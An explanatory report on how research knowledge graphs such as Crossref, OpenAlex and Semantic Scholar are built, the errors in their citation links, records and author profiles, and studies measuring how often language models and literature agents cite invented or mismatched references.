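# Noise in Automatically Built Research Knowledge Graphs and Its Effect on AI Literature Agents

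## How research knowledge graphs are built and how AI literature agents use them

A research knowledge graph is a database that stores papers, authors, journals and institutions as nodes, and the relations between them, such as "cites", "wrote" and "appeared in", as edges. A paper's citation count is the number of "cites" edges that point to its node.

Software builds these graphs by gathering the metadata that publishers register for their papers, extracting reference lists from the papers, and grouping names and titles that appear to belong together. People mainly correct individual records. There is little alternative at this scale. Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues (2023), in *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform*, count 205 million papers and 2.4 billion citation links in one graph. Even a small extract contains many links. Šamárek and Martinek (2026), in *A Graph Approach to the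 Academic Publishing Network*, started with 7,317 articles from one Czech university, added the works that those articles cite at least twice, and arrived at 151,608 nodes and 728,735 edges.

A literature agent is an AI system that searches for papers, reads them and writes a cited review. Companies often sell these agents as "deep research" systems. An agent finds much of its material by querying research knowledge graphs and following their links, so an error in a graph can end up in the review. Noise here means any record or link that would mislead a reader who took it at face value.

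### The main databases, and what each requires before it lists a work

Five databases matter most here:

- Crossref is a nonprofit organisation with which publishers register their works. Each work receives a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code, and the publisher deposits metadata with it: title, authors, journal, date and often the reference list.
- OpenAlex is a free, open graph of more than 320 million works. It grew out of the Microsoft Academic Graph, which Microsoft discontinued in 2021, and Crossref is one of its main sources.
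- Semantic Scholar is a free search site and graph from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle.
- Google Scholar is Google's free search engine for scholarly documents, which its crawlers collect from the web.
- PubMed Central is an archive that holds the full text of journal articles, mostly biomedical and peer-reviewed.

None of the five checks individually whether each paper exists and is genuine, and they require different evidence for an entry. PubMed Central comes closest to a check because it stores the article itself, but this doesn't verify the works in the article's reference list. Google Scholar asks publishers' sites to show at least an abstract or a first page and excludes sites that offer only bibliographic data, but it also carries some entries based only on other papers' reference lists. OpenAlex needs only a recognised identifier or a usable title, according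 to its *Works Overview*. The steps that Kinney and colleagues describe for Semantic Scholar clean, merge and link incoming records, but none of them tests whether the work is real.

Crossref matters most because the others rely on it. It checks only organisations, and only lightly. Crossref's *ISR part two* (2022) says its staff ask whether an applicant meets the membership criteria, whether sanctions rule it out, whether Crossref has expelled it before, whether it has misrepresented itself, and whether it or an affiliate is already a member. Over the preceding year, Crossref had admitted 2,322 members and declined 39 applications, 34 of them effectively from one expelled organisation. Its staff defend the low bar by arguing that new publishers need to join to show that they are adopting good practice, and that open metadata lets everyone else see how a publisher behaves. The second argument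 holds only if someone examines the metadata. Borrego and Urbano (2025) point out in *OpenAlex* that Crossref does not clean the metadata it receives, and publishers' errors pass to the databases downstream.

### From upload to record

Suppose two invented researchers, Lena Hartmann and J. Park, upload a preprint, a paper made public before peer review. It is titled "Night Shifts and Working Memory in Hospital Nurses" and has 40 references. Eight months later, a journal publishes the revised version as "Working Memory After Consecutive Night Shifts".

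The graph builders first collect metadata. The preprint server registers a DOI with Crossref and deposits the title, the two authors' names and the date. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar import the new record, usually with a link to the PDF. Semantic Scholar collects from more than 50 sources and refreshes most of them daily.

The next step is to extract the reference list. Some publishers deposit one, but many Crossref records lack it, and in those cases the software has to recover the references from the PDF. This is difficult because a PDF specifies where characters go on a page but doesn't mark which ones form a title or an author's name. OpenAlex has run about 43 million PDFs through GROBID, an open-source extraction tool, according to OpenAlex's *Full text PDFs*. GROBID is a chain of small models. One labels each line of the document as title page, body, footnote, bibliography and so on.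 Others split the bibliography into entries, and each entry into authors, title, year and pages. An early mistake can affect the later models. For example, if the first model labels the last lines of Hartmann and Park's bibliography as a footnote, the references on those lines are lost. GROBID's developers train each model on realistically flawed input so that it can recover from some of these errors.

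The next step, matching, turns a line of text into an edge. For each of the 40 references, the software looks for the node of the cited work, using the DOI if the reference has one and otherwise comparing whatever details it has. In *A pipeline for matching bibliographic references with incomplete metadata*, Guenci, Heibi and colleagues (2025) counted 698 million references without a DOI among the 1.8 billion in Crossref's April 2025 data. One of their examples is a 2009 report on cattle welfare, which Crossref stores with a title, series, volume, first page, year and only one of its two authors.

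Rules for matching references to papers usually run from strict to loose. Guenci and colleagues describe an algorithm from the Centre for Science and Technology Studies (CWTS), a bibliometric research group. It first requires the same first author's surname, year, journal, volume and starting page. If that fails, it accepts a year that is off by one or a different abbreviation of the journal, and then names that only sound or look alike. Each looser rule finds more genuine citations but also admits some wrong ones. When several candidates fit, the algorithm picks the one with the most citations. This is reasonable for any single reference, but wrong matches then go to papers that are already highly cited.

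Much of the citation network is inferred this way. Of the two billion citation links that Crossref reported in 2026, publishers had supplied nearly half with a DOI, and Crossref's own matching had produced the rest. Kinney and colleagues link citations in Semantic Scholar by approximately matching titles and authors. Databases also differ in how they treat a reference that matches nothing. The simplest policy, described in OpenAlex's *Citations*, is to drop it. If three of the references in Hartmann and Park's paper are to hospital reports that OpenAlex does not hold, the paper's node will have at most 37 outgoing links. Borrego and Urbano explain that Web of Science and Scopus, the two large commercial citation databases, keep such references as secondary entries.

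The journal version is a second copy with a new title and DOI, and a university repository may hold a third. The graph should treat all of them as one work. OpenAlex merges copies that share an identifier, and otherwise compares normalised titles and author names. If it finds no match, it creates a new work. Semantic Scholar groups papers with similar titles and uses a trained model to score each pair. The journal version's title differs enough from the preprint's that either system could leave two nodes, with the citations divided between them. The opposite error merges two separate papers into one node, which then collects the citations of both.

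Author assignment raises the same problem, since "J. Park" could be any of thousands of people. According to *Disambiguation*, OpenAlex's model weighs the name, co-authors, institutions, research topics, citation patterns, and ORCID, a personal identifier that researchers can register. The model can wrongly split one person's work across several profiles or merge several people into one.

Some graph builders add a last step and extract content from the papers' text. A graph of claims might store "night shifts lower working memory scores" as a node with an edge to the paper. Semantic Scholar once did something close to this. *Construction of the Literature Graph in Semantic Scholar* (Ammar, Groeneveld and colleagues, 2018) describes a graph that included the entities papers mention. Kinney and colleagues report that the team later dropped that step. The site instead offers machine-written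 summaries and labels each citation by its purpose (background, use of a method, or comparison of results).

### From record to report

A hospital manager might ask a literature agent whether night work impairs nurses' memory. Agents differ in design, but they usually answer such a question in seven steps, most of which use the graph.

The agent first plans by using a language model to split the question into narrower ones and write search queries. It then sends the queries to one or more databases, which return ranked lists of papers with titles, abstracts, dates and citation counts. The ranking already depends on the graph. Google Scholar's *Publisher Support* calls the number of citations an important part of a work's rank. Search by meaning also depends on the graph, though less visibly. Semantic Scholar represents each paper as an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar papers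 near one another, and Kinney and colleagues explain that the model producing these embeddings learned similarity from pairs of papers in which one cites the other.

Next the agent follows citations, backward to the works a promising paper cites and forward to the works that cite it. It relies entirely on the graph for this step. If the software dropped or misdirected an edge, the agent has no sign that anything is missing, and a wrong edge leads it to a paper that Hartmann and Park never cited.

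At each of these points the agent has more papers than it can read and needs a way to choose. Citation counts are the obvious one, since they come with every search result. OpenAlex also offers a version that corrects for field and age, the field-weighted citation impact:

citations received ÷ citations expected

The numerator counts the paper's citations in its year of publication and the three years after, and the denominator is the average over the same period for works of the same type, year and subfield. If Hartmann and Park's paper received 12 citations where similar papers average 4, its score is 3.0. Four more citations mistakenly credited to it from another paper would raise the score to 4.0.

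Using citation counts as a mark of quality assumes that the graph's edges are correct and that a citation expresses approval. Researchers often cite work for other reasons, including to dispute it, and none of Semantic Scholar's three purpose labels singles out disagreement. Still, counts are easy to obtain and carry some information, and software without a language model uses them in the same way. To reduce noise, Šamárek and Martinek kept only the references that their corpus cited at least twice.

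The agent then reads the papers it has chosen, though it may have access to the full text only for open-access papers and just the abstract for others. Because a language model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, the agent condenses each paper into notes, such as "Hartmann and Park: memory scores fall after three consecutive night shifts". These notes may omit the sample size and the paper's caveats. The agent writes the review largely from the notes, then attaches a reference to each claim, usually taking the title, authors and year from the graph's record.

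An agent's references can come from its language model as well as from the graph. The model's training corpus, the text it learns from before anyone uses it, includes a great deal of literature. Unless the agent's designers prevent it, the model can produce a reference from this training without looking anything up, and the cited paper may not exist.

### Three kinds of noise

Wrong links are incorrect connections between real papers. A spurious citation is any citation link in a graph that matches no genuine act of citing. Spurious citations come from faulty extraction, matching and merging, and from deliberate fraud. Borrego and Urbano recount a case in which a publisher deposited references with Crossref that did not appear in its articles, and the false links spread to other platforms. Crossref's draft rules for members explicitly forbid this. Crossref (2026) consulted on the rules from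 August to October and plans to publish the final version in December. An unsupported citation, by contrast, refers to a real work that does not say what the author cites it for. Its edge in the graph is correct because the author did cite the work.

Other noise consists of records of works that do not exist. A reference to such a work is a fabricated reference (some researchers say "hallucinated" or "ghost" reference), and a database entry created from one is a phantom record. It is hard to tell from a failed search alone whether a reference is fabricated. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found that many unmatched references, those that a checker cannot find in its databases, were to non-academic sources or had titles that the software had parsed badly. They searched Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex first and then Google Scholar, all databases that agents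 also search. A phantom record in any of them could let a fabricated reference pass the check.

How far an alarm can be trusted depends on the base rate, the share of checked items that are bad. A hypothetical checker might catch every fabricated reference and wrongly flag 5% of genuine ones. If 10 of 1,000 references were fabricated, it would raise 10 true alarms and about 50 false ones. If 500 were fabricated, it would raise 500 true alarms and 25 false ones.

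The remaining kind of noise is an accurate record of an unreliable paper, which can occur even when every step of the building process works perfectly. A paper mill, a business that produces papers or sells authorship of them, often with invented data, can place an article in a registered journal, where it receives a DOI, correct metadata and correctly matched references. Crossref's draft rules would expel a member that operates as a paper mill, but Crossref does not assess the content of individual papers. Such a paper can be distinguished by its provenance, the record of where it came from and what has happened to it since. The most formal entry in that record is a retraction, a journal's notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper. OpenAlex stores a retraction flag on each work. If the journal retracts Hartmann and Park's article, the flag can warn the hospital manager only if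 OpenAlex receives the notice and the agent checks the field.

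## Errors the building process makes by itself

The software that builds a research knowledge graph makes mistakes at each step, so the graph can be wrong even when every paper in it is genuine and every author has cited with care. Precision is the share of the graph's links that are correct, and recall is the share of true links that the graph contains. If Hartmann and Park's article cites 40 indexed works and the graph shows 36 links from it, 35 of them correct, precision is 35/36 (97%) and recall is 35/40 (88%).

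Raising one usually lowers the other, as Tkaczyk (2022), who works on matching at Crossref, points out about strict and loose matching rules.

### Reading and matching references

Parsing, which splits a reference into its parts, can fail because of small typographical errors. Crossref's *Reference matching* gives examples from real records: a journal title joined to the volume number ("Transfer11"), a page range with stray spaces ("1 208–1 215"), and dashes replaced by question marks. The same errors cause mistakes in tools that check references for fabrication.

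To measure the effect, Crossref took 2,000 references that publishers had deposited as plain text without a DOI. Its staff then found the right DOI for each one, or established that it had none. Crossref's program at the time parsed each reference into fields and then looked them up. It found 87% of the true links, and 99% of the links it returned were right. A newer program skipped the parsing, used the whole reference as a search query, and checked the best candidates against the text. It found 95% of the true links, and 98% of the links it returned were right. Parsing probably explains much of the difference, since many of the references that only the newer program matched had missing spaces, missing punctuation or garbled characters. One version of the search without the final check found 91% of the true links, but only 77% of the links it returned were right.

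The newer program made 22 wrong links. In seven cases it chose the wrong work, and in the other 15 it supplied a work when the correct answer was none. Some of the wrong targets were close to correct, such as a book in place of one of its chapters.

At a 1% error rate, about ten million of the billion or so links that Crossref has matched automatically would be wrong. This is only a rough guide, because Crossref's test was small and covered only plain-text references. Missing data is a larger problem. According to Crossref's *Metadata Matching* (2026), 101 million of its 180 million records (56%) carry no citation information, so the software has nothing to match.

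About 40% of the 2,000 test references had no DOI, so unmatched references are normal. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), an audit of references in AI survey papers, notes that workshop papers, theses and technical reports are often missing from the indexes.

Published precision figures need a close look. Guenci and colleagues report 100% precision for their own matching tool, with a recall of 76% on carefully annotated references and 58% on Crossref's messier ones when the tool did not search by DOI. The recall figures are informative, but the precision figure isn't, because the test counted an error only if the tool returned one of six DOIs missing from OpenCitations Meta, the one database it searches. The tool could hardly have returned those DOIs, and if it had linked a reference to an unrelated paper, the test would not have counted the mistake.

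The tool's scoring rule, though reasonable, also loses every reference that gives neither a title nor a DOI. It awards up to 15 points for a DOI, 14 for the title, 8 for the pages, 7 for the first author, 3 for the volume and 1 for the year. It normally accepts a match at 26 points, but will go down to about 23 if the best candidate falls just short. Without a title or DOI, a reference can score at most 19. One of Crossref's test references gives only two authors, a journal, a volume, a page and a year.

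Borrego and Urbano found an article with nine references, only five of which appear in its OpenAlex record. One of the four missing references is a monograph that has its own OpenAlex record, so OpenAlex could have linked to it. They also summarise a study by Culbert and colleagues (2025), who compared 16.8 million recent publications indexed in OpenAlex, Web of Science and Scopus. OpenAlex had 586 million references for these publications, while Web of Science and Scopus had about 725 million each.

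The losses are much worse for some literatures. In *Beyond openness*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAlex with Wanfang Data, a commercial Chinese database run by a company that employs one of the researchers. OpenAlex held 734 of 1,987 core Chinese-language journals, and only 24% of the articles in those 734. Only 7% of the articles it held had any references. Among articles matched in both databases for which OpenAlex listed references, the reference counts agreed in about 5% of cases, though one missing reference is enough to cause a mismatch. An agent that tries to follow citations backward from these articles will usually find none.

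### Duplicate records and confused authors

Borrego and Urbano found two unmerged OpenAlex records for one article in *Nature*. The record for the journal version had 3,729 citations, close to the 3,473 on the journal's own site, while the other, attributed to PubMed, had 66,550. Unmerged copies would normally divide a paper's citations, which cannot produce a total that large, so the PubMed record must have gained citations that do not belong to the article. Borrego and Urbano do not establish how. An agent that ranks papers by citations would put the inflated record near the top of almost any list.

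Ordinary duplicates are common. In *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, Zhao and Chen (2025) looked up the papers of 900 scholars from each of China, the United States and Europe. For 176 of the Chinese scholars and 391 of the Americans, OpenAlex returned more than one record for the same title. In the worst case, 8 of one scholar's 23 papers had duplicates.

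Merging can also combine entities that should stay separate. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAlex had assigned an article from the English edition of *Acta Geologica Sinica* to the Chinese edition, which is a separate journal.

Author profiles can split one person's work or combine the work of several people. Borrego and Urbano found the work of the Nobel laureate economist Claudia Goldin spread over three OpenAlex profiles. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites an OpenAlex profile for "Xiaohong Chen" with 19,030 publications, or about 1.3 a day over a 40-year career. ORCID identifiers should resolve such cases, but the software can also attach them wrongly. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, found 164 candidate cases in which an established researcher seemed to have a second, stub profile with the wrong ORCID.

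The largest audit of author identities, Porter's *What It Costs to Trust a Source* (2026), compared OpenAlex and the commercial database Dimensions with the publication records that 30 universities and research institutions keep for their own staff. The institutions' records confirmed 50.4% of the publications that OpenAlex attributed to these people and 69.6% of those that Dimensions did. OpenAlex had split 35.1% of the researchers across several profiles, compared with 19.6% for Dimensions. OpenAlex also had 137,947 author profiles that each spanned more than 40 institutions, while Dimensions had 4,166.

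Porter works for Digital Science, which owns both Dimensions and the software that holds the institutions' records. Some institutions use Dimensions to suggest publications to their staff, and none can use OpenAlex in that way, which may raise the confirmed share for Dimensions. An unconfirmed attribution may also be correct, because the institution may not have recorded the paper yet. Porter did not check a sample to find out how often this was the case, so the result doesn't show that half of OpenAlex's attributions are false. The count of profiles spanning more than 40 institutions is stronger evidence of errors, because it does not depend on the institutions' records and few researchers have 40 employers.

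Zhao and Chen's results suggest that commercial databases do not always do this better. Clarivate, which owns Web of Science, had split 147 of the 900 Chinese scholars and 104 of the Americans across several identifiers, while OpenAlex had split 87 and 54. OpenAlex did worse in other respects, with no profile for 72 of the Chinese scholars and 108 of the Americans. Language-model agents compiled the benchmark, so it has errors of its own.

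### Document type, language, year and author count

Rankings and filters depend on basic fields such as document type and publication year. Mongeon, Hare and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies*, compared 6.6 million records that OpenAlex and Web of Science share, mostly from 2021 to 2023. They treated neither database as the standard, and checked the articles by hand for random samples of the records where the two disagreed.

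| Disagreement | Records | Result of the hand check |
|---|---|---|
| Article or review in OpenAlex, another type in Web of Science | 303,582 | OpenAlex wrong in 93.5% of 645 |
| Article or review in Web of Science, another type in OpenAlex | 8,998 | Web of Science wrong in 68.8% of 584 |
| English in OpenAlex, another language in Web of Science | 12,445 | OpenAlex wrong in 93.9% of 330 |
| English in Web of Science, another language in OpenAlex | 20,211 | Web of Science wrong in about half of 337 |
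| Different publication year | 480,884 | Usually both defensible |
| Different number of authors | 71,133 | OpenAlex right in 74.8% of the 127 papers without a group author |

OpenAlex's clear weakness is classifying documents by type, and most of its errors are editorials, book reviews and letters listed as articles. These errors distort an article's field-weighted citation impact by changing the average it is compared with. If 100 articles in Hartmann and Park's subfield average 4 citations and OpenAlex adds 10 uncited editorials, the average falls to 3.6 and the score of a paper with 12 citations rises from 3.0 to 3.3.

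Differences in year are not always errors, because many articles have two legitimate dates, the day they appear online and the date of the journal issue. OpenAlex tends to record the first and Web of Science the second, though neither does so consistently. If the pattern in Mongeon and colleagues' sample holds, online dates probably explain many of the 162 year differences, in a sample of 463 papers, that Zhao and Chen took to be errors in OpenAlex. Some years are plainly wrong. Zhang and colleagues found a 2012 article that OpenAlex dated 2026, and an agent searching for recent work would have picked it up.

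Author counts also depend on convention. If a paper lists two authors and a consortium with ten members, Web of Science usually counts three authors. OpenAlex counts two or twelve, depending on whether the publisher's web page names the members.

### Where the databases hold up

OpenAlex performs about as well as its commercial rivals for several large-scale uses. Borrego and Urbano cite a study by Thelwall and Jiang (2025) that found it suitable for citation analysis in most fields. The Leiden Ranking, which ranks universities by their publications, has a Web of Science edition and an OpenAlex edition. Mongeon and colleagues note that both place the same universities at the top. Dalhousie University, for example, is 15th in Canada in one edition and 13th in the other. However, the OpenAlex edition includes only about 9.3 million English-language articles and reviews from core journals, where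 the metadata is best.

Random errors average out in large totals, but systematic errors do not. Borrego and Urbano describe a comparison by Scheidsteger and colleagues (2025) of about 335,000 articles from German universities. OpenAlex's field-weighted scores generally agreed with those from three commercial databases for individual articles but differed significantly for particular universities and subjects.

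Audits also go out of date. OpenAlex changed how it matches affiliations in August and September 2026. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) found that OpenAlex is now quite close to Scopus for the German institutions and leading journals it examined, and recommended redoing analyses that used older affiliation data. Mongeon and colleagues used data from February 2024, and OpenAlex has since improved its language labels. Porter's figures date from October 2026, so the author profiles were still a problem after the affiliation update. All these rates are for OpenAlex. Semantic Scholar uses similar steps with different models, and its rates could be better or worse.

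A literature agent gets only part of this benefit. The graph is strongest for English-language articles in established journals, which helps the agent search for them, but errors do not average out when it relies on a single link or citation count.

### How errors add up along a chain

Agents often follow several links in a row, so errors in single links add up. For references like those in Crossref's test, the older program's precision of 99% means that a path of three links is right about 97% of the time. Its recall of 87% matters more, because the graph would contain all three links for only about 66% of true paths (0.87 × 0.87 × 0.87). Links should be more reliable where publishers supply a DOI.

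The same problem is harder in graphs of claims. A language model builds these graphs by reading papers and writing down statements as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "night shifts – reduce – sleep". It can drop a "not", reverse cause and effect, leave out that a result held only for nurses over 50, or credit a paper with a claim that the paper only quotes. Checking precision means comparing a sample of extracted claims with the text. Checking recall is harder, because someone first has to list every claim in the sample papers, and people can disagree about what counts as one claim. The precision of citation matching doesn't indicate how precise claim extraction is, because a reference normally has one correct target, while a sentence can have several fair paraphrases.

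Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that 95% of the extracted links are right. An agent might join three of them: night shifts reduce sleep, poor sleep lowers working memory, and lower working memory leads to medication errors. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three links are right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

so about one chain in seven contains an error. Even a chain without one may not hold, because the three findings could come from different groups of people.

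Real errors occur in clusters. A badly parsed PDF can spoil every claim from one paper, and a model that misreads one kind of sentence will misread it wherever it occurs. If the average accuracy stays at 95%, this clustering makes fully correct chains more common. The share of correct chains ranges from 85%, when no two errors fall in the same chain, to 95%, when the errors always fall in the same chains. The 86% calculated for independent errors is therefore close to the worst case.

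That reassurance holds only if the links used in chains are as accurate as the average link, and they may well be worse. Chains run more often through nodes with many links, and a node has too many links when the software has wrongly merged two things into one. Porter found this pattern among authors. Porter set aside researchers who had two matched profiles on the same paper, because at least one of those profiles had to belong to someone else. These researchers were 2.1% of those matched in OpenAlex but held 13% of the attributed works, and the institutions confirmed only 36.4% of those works. If the links that chains use were right 90% of the time, the chance that all three links in a chain are right, assuming independent errors, would fall to 73%.

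Merging two concepts into one node can create false chains even when every extracted link is faithful to its paper. In medical papers, "RA" can mean rheumatoid arthritis or retinoic acid. Suppose a graph stores both as one node, and each has ten causes and ten effects. The node then has 20 links in and 20 out, which makes 400 possible two-link chains. Half of them join a cause of one to an effect of the other, and checking each link against its source would not reveal the error.

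## How language models produce false references

The errors described so far come from software that misreads genuine references or links them to the wrong paper. Language models introduce errors earlier, when they write the reference. Researchers use these models to draft papers and format bibliographies, and literature agents are built on them, so the same mistakes can appear in published papers and in agents' reviews.

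### Why a model writes a reference and not a blank

A language model writes one short piece of text at a time. It calculates how probable each possible next piece is, given the text so far, and usually picks one of the most probable. These probabilities come from the training corpus, where references follow a rigid pattern of surnames, year, title, journal, volume, pages and DOI. After a sentence about nurses' memory and the words "as shown by", a surname is far more probable than an admission that the writer has no source, because published papers almost never contain one.

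A model is more likely to continue from a surname to a real paper if its training corpus repeats that paper's details often. Thousands of authors cite a famous paper in nearly the same words, so the most likely continuation at each step is usually correct. Hartmann and Park's article might appear only twice. The model then has little evidence for each detail and produces something typical instead: a surname common in sleep research, a title in the usual style, a journal that publishes such work. Each choice is reasonable, but the combination may match no paper, and a model working from memory doesn't check the result against a database. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), the Berkeley professor Dan Klein calls such systems "plausibility engines".

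Later training may strengthen this tendency. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored questions. Nine of the ten main ones give no credit for "I don't know", as the newsletter dustincoledata notes in *classroom edition 4 why do ai models hallucinate*. If a wrong answer costs nothing and a guess is right with probability p, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so even a 5% chance is worth taking. If a wrong answer cost one point, guessing would earn

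p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

on average, which beats abstaining only when p is above 0.5.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *PaperAsk* that reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that score well, also favours answers that look complete. They infer this from how models behave and did not test it directly. The AI company Anthropic has another hypothesis, which concerns questions about people. Its model declines to answer by default unless it recognises the name, and according to dustincoledata, an invented answer may begin when this recognition step goes wrong.

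The user's request also affects how often models produce false references. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Stricter citation requirements in the prompt were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references. Their automated check searched Crossref, OpenAlex and the preprint server arXiv, so some of these references may be genuine works that the check failed to match.

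Identifiers are especially hard for language models to write from memory. A paper's topic gives some guidance about its likely title but none about the digits of its PubMed ID, the number assigned to each record in PubMed, the main US index of biomedical papers. In September 2025, PNAS published a commentary on immune structures around the ageing brain. Its two authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed IDs into formatted references and had not checked the output. Most of the more than ten references could not be traced in public databases. PNAS retracted the commentary on 6 July 2026, as 李 and 梅 (2026) report in *谁的锅？因为虚假引用，他们的文章被知名期刊撤了*. The journal also objected to an AI-made figure.

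Looking up each number in PubMed would have returned the correct reference. Without looking it up, a model can only write a reference that fits the surrounding text, and the result suggests that Copilot did this for most of the list. Such references are now common in the literature. Zhao and colleagues conservatively estimate that authors cited 146,932 non-existent works in 2025.

### Four ways a reference can be false

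Hartmann and Park's article can illustrate the four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Example | How a reader can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented work (a fabricated reference) | "Hartmann and Park, *Sleep Loss and Recall in Ward Nurses*", which nobody wrote | Search for the title and authors |
| Real work, wrong details | Their real article, with the wrong year and volume | Compare each detail with the publisher's record |
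| Working link to the wrong paper | Their real title, with a DOI that opens a paper on cataracts | Open the link and compare titles |
| Right paper, no support (an unsupported citation) | Their real article, cited as proof that night shifts cause medication errors | Read the article |

A language model can also give an invented work a working DOI that belongs to another paper. A reader who only clicks the link will see a real article, and graph-building software that trusts the DOI will add a false citation to that article.

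### Writing from memory

Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, tested the references that models produce with search switched off. On 10 March 2026, they asked the paid web versions of GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 for exactly ten peer-reviewed references, from 2020 or later, on each of ten topics in neurocritical care (intensive care for patients with brain injury or disease). The prompt told the models to rely on their training data and not to fabricate. Two specialists, who did not know which model had produced each reference, looked up all 300 by DOI and in PubMed, Crossref and Google Scholar.

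| Model | Fully accurate | Real work, wrong details | Invented work |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77 | 15 | 8 |
| GPT-5.3 | 31 | 42 | 27 |
| Grok-4 | 27 | 23 | 50 |
| All 300 references | 135 (45%) | 80 (27%) | 85 (28%) |

The choice of model clearly makes a large difference. Rates for single topics are less reliable because each rests on only ten references per model. Grok-4, for example, invented none on one topic and nine out of ten on each of two others. The prompt probably raised the overall rates because it required a full list and allowed only recent papers, which other authors have had less time to cite.

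The models gave no identifier for 54% of the invented works, compared with 14% of the fully accurate references. A missing identifier is therefore a useful but unreliable warning. DeepSeek-V3, for example, supplied identifiers for all eight of its invented works.

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) found a clearer effect of topic in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o for six short literature reviews with at least 20 citations each, using prompts that supplied no papers. Of the 176 citations, 35 (20%) were invented, and 64 of the 141 real ones contained errors, most often in the DOI. The reviews covered three disorders that researchers have studied to very different degrees. GPT-4o invented 6% of the citations on depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. This fits the explanation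 that models better reproduce the details of papers that appear more often in the training corpus. The evidence is limited, though, because the 176 citations come from only six documents, and citations within the same document are not independent.

GPT-4o attached a DOI to 33 of the invented works, and 21 of these DOIs opened an unrelated article. A checker that tests only whether a DOI works would have passed all 21.

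The rate at which language models invent references from memory has not fallen steadily. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were to invented works, as Linardon and colleagues recount. Those rates don't form a clean trend with later ones because the topics and prompts differed. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), gives a fairer comparison over time. It tested eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting prompts, where the citations were to court cases rather than papers. Early GPT-4o models improved greatly on GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 then did worse, inventing 6.57% of its citations.

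Stanford researchers tracked known weaknesses of language models over time and found that the newest models almost never cite works that do not exist, as the Russian journalist Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. If this holds across fields, invented works will become a smaller share of the problem, and the other three outcomes will matter more.

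### Writing with search

Search adds the titles, addresses and identifiers of real pages to the text the model is continuing, which makes the model more likely to copy a real reference than to compose one. But the model still writes the reference piece by piece. Unless its designers restrict its references to the pages it has retrieved, it can write an address from memory or attach the wrong one. Even with that restriction, it can cite a page for a claim that does not appear there.

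Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether cited links had ever existed. They collected about 23,000 links from answers that ten Google, OpenAI and Anthropic systems gave to research questions. If a link failed and the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had never saved the page, they counted it as invented. The share of invented links ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for the deep research version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are estimates because the archive misses some real pages, and they cover all web links, not just papers.

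Archive records can also help show where dead links come from. The archive held none of the dead links from four OpenAI models with search, which suggests that the models wrote the addresses without retrieving the pages. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent had once worked, so the agent had probably found those pages in an outdated index.

Together, the two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler systems with search. The gap is weak evidence about deep research in general, because Gemini's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5% of its links. Rao and colleagues suspect that Gemini's agent blends patterns from the addresses it has retrieved, but they could not inspect its design.

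Their second test used newer models on questions from 32 fields, and 8.2% of 168,021 links failed, counting failures of every kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

*PaperAsk* shows how a search system can attach a working link to the wrong paper. Wu and colleagues used the ordinary web interfaces of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with search on, gave them the exact titles of computer science preprints on arXiv, and asked for the full reference to each. An ordinary web search for any of these titles finds the paper at once. A request counted as a failure if any entry was missing or wrong. Requests for three titles failed 2–9% of the time, and requests for ten failed 48–98%.

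Gemini failed 3% of the three-title requests and 48% of the ten-title ones. Longer requests have more chances to fail, but that explains only part of the rise. If errors were independent, those rates would correspond to about 1% of entries being wrong in the short lists and 6% in the long ones. Wu and colleagues found that the systems gathered material from many pages besides the ones requested, including code repositories with conflicting details.

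GPT-5 mostly handled the clutter by returning fewer references than requested. Gemini always returned the full number, but 35% of its ten-title answers contained an arXiv identifier that belonged to a different paper. A user would notice GPT-5's short list immediately but would have to open Gemini's links to find the errors.

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) shows the same gap between a working identifier and a correct one. Jeong gave ten biomedical search tools and a large set of unsolved research questions to three open-weight models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, which anyone can download and run. Only about 35 of the 4,863 identifiers in their answers (0.7%) led to no record. Jeong's first count was more than ten times too high because it treated temporary refusals by database servers as missing records.

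The 0.7% probably understates how often the models made up a number. PubMed numbers its records with few gaps, so most invented PubMed IDs would open some real paper. Clinical trial registries use only a small share of their possible numbers, so an invented trial number usually matches no trial. GLM-5.1's failures fit this pattern. About 15% of its identifiers did not exist, and most of these were trial numbers that it gave from memory although it had search tools. DeepSeek-V4 also had search tools, but it answered 31% of one set of 1,969 questions without searching.

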